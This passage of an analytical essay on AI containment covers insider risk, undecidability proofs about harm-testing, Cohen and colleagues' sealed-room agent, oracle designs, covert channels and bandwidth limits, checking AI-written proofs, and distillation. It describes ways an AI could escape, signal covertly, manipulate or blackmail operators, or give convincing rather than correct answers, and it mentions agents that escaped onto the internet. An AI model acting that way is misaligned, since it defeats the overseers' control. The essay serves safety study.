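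### What confining the developers costs

Strict rules shrink the pool of people willing to do the work. The best AI researchers can choose among employers, and many have partners with careers of their own. Clearance rules would exclude others. Those who still accept will tend to be the people who believe most strongly in the project. They may be excellent engineers, but a site also needs people prepared to say the work should stop.

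The Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can weaken dissent, even from eminent scientists. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after concluding that Germany would not build a bomb, and had to agree not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. In July 1945 Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures, mostly in Chicago, on a petition urging President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb. Its supporters had no other lawful way to be heard, but the petition moved through official channels so slowly that it did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

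An AI site would have the same problem with warnings about its own safety. Even at OpenAI, which was not a sealed site, news of the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. Separate compartments limit what one spy can steal, but they would make this failure more likely because they also keep employees from putting together two observations that would be alarming in combination.

If the internal channels fail, an employee can go to an outsider, and the site's owners have strong reasons to prevent that. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. A secure site could instead give staff access to inspectors who have full clearance, do not report to its management and can order a pause. A few more people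 could then leak secrets, but that risk seems small compared with the risk of letting a frightened engineer speak only to the managers who dismissed the last warning.

Departing employees also take what they know with them, even after the company deletes their accounts. Most of what a researcher knows about training methods loses value as competitors make the same discoveries, so a year of paid leave before starting a similar job would protect some of it. A permanent ban would protect more, but California, where several leading laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for competitors.

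An operator's knowledge of a site's defences can stay useful after they leave. They may remember which alarms the night shift ignores, or which manager always approves urgent requests. Security staff can change passwords and monitoring rules in an afternoon, but habits like these may last until somebody retrains the team. A site with frequent rotation and high turnover would have to retrain its team constantly.

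## What can be proved about containment

A mathematical proof that an AI system will stay contained would not depend on whether staff respond to alarms. Such proofs are rare. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collected many people's claims that humans could or could not control advanced AI, and found little rigorous argument on either side. Two papers do offer theorems. One proves that no general test can identify every program that will harm people, and the other describes a confined agent that eventually has no reason to influence the outside world.

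### A perfect test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, treat a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes in a description of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. They grant that somebody has already written a perfect definition of harm in a programming language. Containment then needs two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "yes" if running R on D would harm humans and "no" otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if the answer is "yes" and allows it if the answer is "no". Harm must always finish, and it must not hurt anyone while computing its answer.

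The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs eventually finish, or *halt*, and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program T and every input I, whether T halts on I. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the test on its own code and then did the opposite of what the test predicted, so the test would be wrong about that program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

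Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect test for halting:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I does no harm by itself, because T only changes symbols in its own memory.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans, a procedure that is certain to harm people and takes a finite time.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful procedure. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
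4. Suppose that the function Harm exists, and apply it to HaltHarm with T and I as the input. Its answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The argument works even if nobody runs HaltHarm. T could be a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists. A perfect test for harm would have to be able to settle that question too.

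Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine *containable* if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program a general-purpose computer can and has at least one harmful operation available. Containment requires predicting harm, which no program can do in every case, so they conclude that no program can compute containment.

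The paper's title claims more than its theorem proves. The theorem shows that no single program can take every program and every input and always finish with the right answer. Harm can still be prevented, for example by never switching the machine on or by giving it no harmful operations. These precautions fail the paper's definition only because they also block harmless runs.

A more intelligent checker would not get around the theorem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that any physical machine, including a quantum computer, can compute only what Turing's simple theoretical machines can, although it may be much faster. If that is right, a superintelligent checker has the same limit as an ordinary one.

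### What the halting argument leaves possible

A company only needs an answer about the system in its own data centre, not about every possible program, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Fox makes the same point about Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends Turing's to nearly every question about what programs compute. It can still be possible to settle the question for a particular program. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless.

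This reply is correct, but it helps less with agents than with simpler programs. HaltHarm is one fixed program, yet no test can sort all its possible inputs into safe and harmful. An agent that runs whatever code it writes or receives resembles HaltHarm in this way. Engineers might prove that it is safe on one task, but no procedure will give the right answer for every task somebody might set it.

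Fox also objects to using Rice's theorem for containment. The theorem covers only a program's inputs and outputs, but a program can also leak information through how it runs. For example, it might write a secret into memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Fox concludes that containment may not be undecidable, though he suspects that it is. His objection weakens the argument from Rice's theorem, but the argument from HaltHarm probably still holds. If running T leaks nothing, a program that runs T and then prints a secret leaks that secret exactly when T halts.

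A checker can also refuse anything it cannot clear. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users load into its kernel. It rejects a program unless it can show that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, and programmers rewrite rejected programs until they pass. But such a checker will always reject some harmless programs, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states.

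No rulebook can eventually clear every harmless program. Suppose one could, and an engineer ran it alongside a perfect simulation of HaltHarm. The simulation would eventually reach the harmful procedure if HaltHarm were harmful, and the rulebook would eventually clear it if it were harmless. The engineer would always get an answer, so the two together would be a perfect test for harm, which cannot exist.

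Wrongly rejecting a few strange programs is acceptable for most purposes, but a strict checker might reject nearly every useful AI system, because nobody knows how to prove much about a large trained model. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes constructing AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, meaning that they satisfy a chosen standard of good behaviour. It would also require the AI always to stop after a finite number of steps. Today's models do not come with such proofs. Engineers can prove that a routine multiplies numbers correctly, but that doesn't tell them whether a model with billions of trained weights will produce good advice.

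Another reply is that real computers have finite memory, while Turing's proof allows unlimited memory. A finite machine that follows fixed rules, with no outside input, must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle an observer could always find out which. In practice this is infeasible, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an AI cluster has trillions of times as many bits.

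A limit on time is more useful than a limit on memory. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) deals with agents that accept correction and shutdown. No algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate this requirement, but a fast randomized algorithm can check whether it does so within a fixed number of steps. A time limit misses dangerous programs that run too slowly to finish within it, a drawback that *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) identifies for a similar test. A company could reset the agent when the checked period ends. That would cover the agent's own actions, but not a program it wrote during that period, which somebody else might run for years.

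The theorem also applies to ordinary software, because nothing in the proof depends on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this. They write that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They also point out that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. Engineers have already found ways to work within the theorem's limits on ordinary software, although Yuan (2021) quotes Alfonseca as saying that the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds AGI.

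One of the paper's own examples shows how much people can do case by case. A *busy beaver* is a program that writes the most symbols before halting of any program its size. Identifying busy beavers is undecidable in general. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 programs with only five internal states had still not been resolved. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The example is only partly encouraging, because this took decades of work on tiny programs.

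After the paper's journal publication attracted press attention, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) rightly concludes that the argument does not rule out practical work on making future AI safe. Researchers could verify the seL4 kernel against an exact specification, but a general-purpose agent has no such specification. The bigger obstacle is therefore writing down what counts as harm, a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues assume has been solved.

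### An agent with nothing to gain outside

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter design one agent and prove a result about it, rather than trying to test arbitrary programs. They revised the design in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

The agent learns by reinforcement and chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. This would normally be dangerous in a very capable system, because the agent might get more reward by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward than by doing its task. To keep that control, it would have to stop people from interfering.

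Cohen and colleagues remove this incentive with a sealed room and a short horizon. An operator enters the room containing the computer, and the only door locks. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A fixed number of steps makes up an *episode*. If the operator presses a button to leave early, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

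The agent chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. Suppose it could trick the operator into building a machine outside that would take over the power grid. The operator cannot start building until the door opens, and by then the agent's rewards for the episode are final, so the plan could not increase that reward even if it were certain to work.

The seal is therefore meant to keep the outside world from affecting the agent's reward during the episode, whereas Guillotine's layers are meant to hold an agent that is trying to get out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such seal, so acting on the outside world could seem useful for passing their test.

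The argument so far has a gap, because the computer stores the rewards in memory. The agent might conclude that its true reward is the number in memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then have a reason to persuade the operator to have someone change that number after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the agent's experience equally well, so the agent could not learn which is right from more experience of the same kind.

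Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent initially favour *world-models* that use less memory during an episode. A world-model is a program that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. Each one can use ℓ memory cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is one tenth, a model that uses six more cells than another starts with a millionth of the other's weight, other things being equal.

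A world-model in which someone later tampers with the reward must simulate events outside the room to predict that reward, which should take extra workspace. If the reward is just what the operator typed, the model doesn't need to simulate the outside world until the episode is over. The revised version also counts the program's internal states as workspace, so a model cannot avoid the workspace penalty by storing information there.

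### The theorem and its conditions

A world-model is *benign*, roughly speaking, if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no advantage in influencing the outside world. The theorem concerns ν̂ᵢ, the world-model that the agent considers most probable at the start of episode i and uses for planning. It has two main conditions:

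- **Prior support.** The true environment, μ, is one of the world-models that the agent considers. The agent also learns from a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, and the mentor's way of choosing must be among the possibilities it considers.
- **Space requirements.** With probability 1, any world-model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more workspace during an episode than μ does.

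If both conditions hold, then:

lim(β→0) P[there is an i₀ such that ν̂ᵢ is benign for every i > i₀] = 1

The designers can make the workspace penalty severe enough that the agent will, with probability as close to 1 as they like, reach a point after which it always plans with a benign model. The theorem does not guarantee a probability of exactly 1 for any particular penalty.

The proof combines three facts. With enough experience, the agent's preferred model becomes and stays accurate. A severe enough penalty makes it very likely that this model eventually uses no more workspace than μ. By the second condition, an accurate model that was not benign would use more than μ, so the preferred model must then be benign.

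Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward, on average, as its human mentor would, while consulting the mentor less and less. This makes their theorem that the agent is unambitious much more interesting, because a machine that did nothing would also satisfy that theorem.

### The seal, the memory and the wait

The 2019 paper includes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box and types by interrupting laser beams. Around the glass box are, from the inside out, a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining, although the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator, if air leaks into either vacuum.

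Cohen and colleagues even check whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. A typical person blocks about one every few years. Vibrations in the solid support under the glass box are a more serious problem, and the paper suggests ways to cancel them but doesn't fully solve it. Cohen and colleagues think a country or a large company could afford the room. They may be right, but the room would rule out the package repositories, outside monitoring and other connections that real clusters rely on. The seal also has to be very good, because if outside events can affect the reward during an episode, the agent again has a reason to influence them. The theorem separately assumes that nobody tampers with the computer.

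The condition about workspace is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. For ten simulated tasks, Cohen and colleagues compared the size of the environment with the width of a successful agent's neural network, a rough measure of memory. Agents in larger environments generally had wider networks. However, the two largest environments were the same size, and their agents had networks of width 400 and 1,600, so size was not the only influence. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues had found no such data, and they do not claim to have settled the matter.

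The theorem also gives no value for i₀. The agent might become unambitious after a hundred episodes or after a hundred billion, and its operators could not tell from good behaviour that it had done so. A more severe penalty does not necessarily make this happen sooner, because it also lowers the true model's starting weight, so that model needs more evidence to overtake simpler, inaccurate ones.

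Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for the period before i₀. They expect that well before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door ends its reward. The mentor could teach it this through repetition. That sounds reasonable, but it leaves the agent without a guarantee in this early period, when one would be most welcome.

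Nobody can build the agent as described. It might have to consider every computable world-model to satisfy the first condition, and Cohen and colleagues call the agent "not remotely tractable". They hope that a practical system could copy its safety features. The proof would not automatically apply to such a system, because today's agents do not choose among explicit world-models with a known memory penalty. Training a neural network on rewards from short episodes also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue only those rewards.

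### Comparing the assumptions

The two theorems are compatible, because they start from very different assumptions.

| | Alfonseca and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Every program on every input | One agent with a known design |
| Definition of harm | Assumed to exist and to be perfect | Not needed |
| Computing resources | Unlimited | Unlimited, but with a penalty for memory used during an episode |
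| Physical surroundings | No particular housing | A sealed room and an untampered computer |
| What the theorem establishes | No test for harm is right in every case | The agent very probably ends up with no reason to influence the outside |

Cohen and colleagues get a positive result by controlling the design and asking an easier question. They only have to show what the agent stands to gain, not predict everything it will do or decide whether each action is harmful. The halting argument still allows case-by-case work like this. However, the guarantee does not cover harm that the agent causes without an incentive to do so.

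### The operator leaves with the answer

When the episode ends, the door opens and the operator leaves, presumably to use what the AI wrote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the operator can then act as the AI's agent, "knowingly or unknowingly". Under the theorem, the AI is unlikely in the long run to plan to use the operator this way, but its answer may still be unsafe to use.

Suppose the operator asks for a new treatment for a disease. The room contains no patients to test it on, so the reward depends on how good the proposal looks to the operator. The agent therefore has an incentive to be convincing, but to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. The agent will not have planned any injuries the treatment later causes, but it also had no reason to prevent them.

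Cohen and colleagues do not regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can discover the mistake, learn from it and return to the room with better questions. They also suggest variants that would reward correct answers more reliably, including one in which two agents argue against each other. Learning from mistakes works well for a faulty mathematical proof, which hurts nobody while experts look for the error, but people may discover a mistake in a medicine or a bridge only because somebody has died.

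Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world after leaving. This reply is sound, but an operator who does nothing outside also cannot use the agent's answer, which the room was built to obtain.

If the agent's answer were a program, it would be especially difficult to handle outside the room. The theorem covers the agent in its room, but not a program it wrote that runs on somebody else's computer. The recipient has to decide whether running the program would harm anyone. No general test can decide this for every program, but the recipient can still study this particular one or refuse to run it until someone has proved what it does.

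## Letting answers out

An operator who leaves the sealed room with an answer faces a dilemma that the philosopher David Chalmers described in 2010. He imagined building advanced AI in a virtual world from which nothing could leak, so that people could study it before letting it affect the real one. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", because the system has to affect people to be useful to them, and some information leaves as soon as anyone observes it.

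### Impossible or pointless

Chalmers is right that nobody can seal a system completely and also watch it. A machine that nobody watches can be sealed, though. It would still draw power and give off heat, but that hardly matters if nobody measures either.

His stronger argument is that a system could influence the people able to release it. If it could talk to them, it could promise to cure diseases and end poverty. Even without talking to them, a system that had read enough human writing could predict how observers would react to its behaviour, and act in ways that led them to let it out. Chalmers therefore also wanted to keep information about people from reaching the system, which is impossible for models that learn from human text. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, though nobody has built one. He expected that keeping earlier systems in a virtual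 world would give people at least some time to observe them safely.

A leakproof system would be pointless only if nothing at all got out. A drug company with two candidate medicines and money for one trial would pay a great deal for a reliable one-word answer about which to test. That word could also determine which drug thousands of patients take. In Chalmers's own plan, people watch the virtual world to decide whether to release the system, and that single yes or no could have a larger effect than anything else the project produces. The amount of information that leaves is therefore a poor guide to its value or danger, although it is much easier to measure than either.

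### Measuring a leak

Covert channels, paths not intended to carry information, can be physical as well as digital. Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

A channel's *capacity* is the highest rate at which a receiver can reliably get information through it, usually in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the sender can choose among k signals that the receiver never confuses, and can send r of them each second, the capacity C is

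C = r × log₂ k

A fan with two distinguishable speeds that changes once a second has a capacity of one bit per second. Four speeds would double it. Noise lowers the capacity, because the sender has to repeat things. If the receiver misreads a two-speed signal with probability p, the capacity becomes

C = r × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

Misreading 11 per cent of the signals cuts the capacity in half. The capacity falls to zero only when the receiver misreads half of them, which is no better than guessing. Defenders can add noise, or release outputs on a fixed timetable so that the timing carries no message. These measures usually leave some capacity, so a site has to decide how much it can tolerate.

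The answer depends on what the site is meant to keep in. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, and an agent has written a five-kilobyte file, about the size of the eighty lines of code the researcher copied out of the imaginary cluster.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for the weights to leave | Time for the file to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 0.005 seconds |
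| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | About 250,000 years | About 11 hours |

A limit on the output rate helps against theft by giving defenders time to notice it. In July 2026 OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents were back on the internet. In that time, a thief could copy about 95 per cent of these weights at one megabyte a second, but less than one per cent at ten kilobytes a second.

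The calculation assumes that the limit covers all routes out combined and that the thief needs the weights at full size. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, would halve the time.

Even the slower limit would barely inconvenience the researchers, who could still take out 864 megabytes a day, or more than 100 million words of text. But it wouldn't hinder an agent with something harmful to send either. To hold the five-kilobyte file back for 11.6 days, the company would have to allow only one byte every 200 seconds, and then nobody could use the system for ordinary work. Bandwidth limits do almost nothing for the effect boundary. They do protect the copy boundary, but not fully, because a model can be distilled from its answers alone.

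### Anthropic's limit

Anthropic announced such a bandwidth limit on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). It was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that the company applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic called the bandwidth limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

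The announcement gave no figure, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. The company also aimed ASL-3 mainly at non-state attackers. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes whether Anthropic met even that standard. It quotes a passage in the company's policy that excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. This gap is significant because an insider may be able to change the limit or avoid the network altogether.

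The idea is sound, and it is one of the few security measures that work better as models get bigger. Anthropic presents it as protection for the weights, which are the only thing it can protect.

### Fewer permitted answers

Some researchers have tried to limit an AI system's effects by limiting what it can say. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described two such designs in 2017, after Armstrong had warned that oracles were not particularly safe.

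In a low-bandwidth design, the oracle picks its answer from a short list that people wrote in advance. Its choice from n replies carries at most log₂ n bits. More importantly, people can check each reply before asking the question. If a city asks which of five approved contractors should repair a bridge, the oracle can do no more harm than naming the worst of the five.

The protection weakens as people ask more questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of more than a million possibilities, so a site has to count bits across all its users. If each of the forty researchers on the imaginary cluster asked 25 yes-or-no questions a day, their answers would take 40 days to carry as much information as the five-kilobyte file. This limit makes it harder to smuggle out code, but it doesn't prevent the harm a single wrong answer could do, such as one about whether a reactor is safe to restart.

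How much this restriction reduces the oracle's usefulness depends on the question. A chemist with a list of 1,024 molecules needs only ten bits to learn which is the most promising, and that could save years of work. But the oracle can't suggest a molecule that isn't on the list, explain its choice or write a program. People would mostly lose the answers they had not thought of themselves, which are a large part of the reason to build a very capable system.

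Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows longer answers but changes what the system gains from them. Suppose a town asks how much damage next month's floods will do:

1. The oracle writes its prediction, and nobody reads it yet.
2. A random device that the oracle cannot influence decides whether to hide the prediction. It might do so 1 per cent of the time.
3. If the device hides the prediction, nobody reads it. After the floods, a program compares it with the actual damage and gives the oracle a score.
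4. If the device does not hide the prediction, the town reads it and the oracle gets a reward of zero, whatever happens next.

Let E equal 1 when the device hides the answer and 0 when people read it, and let S be the answer's accuracy score. The reward is R = E × S. An answer that frightened or flattered its readers could not increase R, because R is zero whenever people read the answer. The best strategy is to predict accurately what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

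The town learns what the floods would do if it had no warning, which is useful even though acting on the warning makes the prediction false. But the method works only for answers that can be scored without being used. If the oracle's design for a new flood barrier is hidden, nobody will build it, so waiting a month won't show whether it works. The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets a meaningful score on only one question in a hundred. Its designers could hide more answers during training, but the town cannot use hidden answers.

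As with the agent in the sealed room, training does not guarantee that the oracle will pursue only this reward. Running several copies at once would create another problem, because people might read one copy's answer and change the outcome that determines another copy's score.

Bostrom suggested a different restriction, in which several slightly different oracles answer the same question and people see the answer only if all of them agree. This suits questions with one short correct answer, because two honest oracles would almost never write the same essay. Oracles that learned from the same data may also make the same mistake.

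### Checking an answer first

A site that wants long, open-ended answers can have somebody check them before they leave. Checking is most valuable when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, a computer can take longer than the age of the universe to find which two large prime numbers were multiplied to give a particular result, but it can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second by multiplying them.

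Mathematicians can get close to this with *formal proof*. They write a theorem and every step of its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The result of the check doesn't depend on how clever or dishonest the author was. If the program accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, unless the program has a bug, which is unlikely.

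Someone still has to check that the author did not add a convenient axiom or leave a placeholder where a step should be, though software can detect both. It is harder to tell whether the formal theorem means what its author claims. For example, a valid proof about "bounded flows" is of little use if the code defines a bounded flow as one that never moves.

*Independent reproduction* means a second team gets the same result on its own, for instance by repeating an experiment in another laboratory. Asking the same model again is a weak substitute, since the model may repeat its mistake. A company that keeps its model closed also prevents outsiders from testing claims about what the model can do.

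In *code review*, a programmer reads another's code before accepting it, usually after running tests. The GitHub maintainer who rejected the malicious code in July 2026 did this. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour could check the eighty lines from the imaginary cluster in about 16 minutes. A program of 300,000 lines would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, and few people stay attentive for that long. Tests are faster but cover only the situations that someone anticipated.

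### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Outsiders could not use the model, but anyone could download its results and build on them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results. On average, each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

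In August, OpenAI published a 249-page document containing ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had machine-checked Lean proofs. If each group has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372, and people have to read the rest to check them.

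OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, fixing problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

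Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an audit by OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI's audit found the error, the company could have run that audit before publishing.

At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. That count is weak evidence about whether the remaining manuscripts are correct, because it isn't clear how many of them anybody has read carefully. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to read all 722. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made an informed guess that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that there are some errors, possibly serious ones.

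The most famous claims also lacked outside confirmation when they appeared. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* listed among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. It reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims and that the independent group advising OpenAI had not endorsed them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, however, reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs. The more cautious account fits better with OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

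Some of the manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. The mathematician Melissa Lee, in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varies, though. Another mathematician told Scientific American that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

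Experts could estimate how reliable the collection is by picking 50 of the results without Lean proofs at random and checking them thoroughly. If they found no serious errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of such results contained one. OpenAI could easily afford this, and it would be more informative than a list of the errors that people happened to notice.

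Claims about the model are harder to check than the proofs. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget, the company did not publish the prompts, and Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A proof can be correct even if OpenAI's account of how the model found it is wrong, but people need an accurate account to judge how capable a closed system has become.

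### When the code and the claim differ

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean check were relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

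The second case concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of five physicists released the Lean code first and held back the 1,147-page text while they checked it. Lean code lets a computer check every line of a proof, but not whether an announcement describes the theorem correctly. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the code proves much less than the announcement suggested. It points out that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless other methods establish further properties. The blog is openly hostile to the project, but anyone can look up the exclusion.

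The committee's plan to hold back the text also did not work for long. The blog reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to produce similar explanations from it. A site that releases an answer in one form should therefore assume that outsiders can reconstruct other forms, including parts it meant to withhold.

### Answers that resist checking

Even a perfect check of correctness doesn't show that an answer is harmless. A correct proof that a widely used encryption method is easy to break would pass Lean's checks and be extremely dangerous to publish. Somebody still has to consider what people could do with a result, and that usually requires different experts from those who check it.

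Most of what people want from AI systems is much harder to check than mathematics. If a company asks whether to close a factory, there is no formal statement to prove. The company can verify the sales figures in the answer, but a selection of true figures can still mislead. If it closes the factory, it will never see what would have happened otherwise. A second adviser may catch a bad argument, provided it is not another copy of the same model.

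Long programs lie in between. Engineers can state exactly what a sorting routine should do and prove that it does it. The proof for the seL4 kernel, published in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including the work on tools. AI may greatly reduce the work such proofs take. Mint reports that formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes solution took OpenAI's model 17 hours. But engineers would still have to work out what a hospital's booking system should do in every situation, and a verified program can still do the wrong thing if its specification is faulty.

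Random sampling also helps less with programs and advice than with the manuscripts. It can show that most outputs are good, but if one in 10,000 contains a deliberate flaw, a company that inspects 5 per cent of them has only a 5 per cent chance of inspecting the flawed one. Reviewers have to read all of any code that controls something important, which may require keeping the program short.

Designs for physical things eventually need a physical test. Engineers can simulate a bridge using well-understood physics, then build it and load it gradually. Trials of a new medicine can take years, and they happen outside the secured site, on people the system was not supposed to be able to affect. Starting with a few volunteers limits the harm, but even a small trial requires releasing the system's answer from the site.

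## Outputs that shape other models

An answer can pass every check and still change another AI system. A company can train a new model on it, an agent can read it in shared storage, or engineers can use it in the software that builds the next model. In all three cases the original model's weights stay in place, so a guard watching for stolen files would not notice.

### Copying a model through its answers

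In distillation, a *student* model, usually smaller or weaker, learns to imitate a *teacher* model. Someone writes many prompts, collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to give similar ones. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A competitor can distill a model without permission, because the student needs only text that any customer can get.

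On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on political topics that would satisfy censors |
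| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, it says. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. If the 24,000 accounts had shared the work equally, each would have had about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The real split was surely uneven, but a limit on each account would probably have caught only the carelessly run accounts.

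The copying also takes much less data than stealing the weights. If each answer were five kilobytes, like the file from the imaginary cluster, 16 million answers would total 80 gigabytes, or 8 per cent of that cluster's trillion bytes of weights, and would all leave as ordinary customer traffic.

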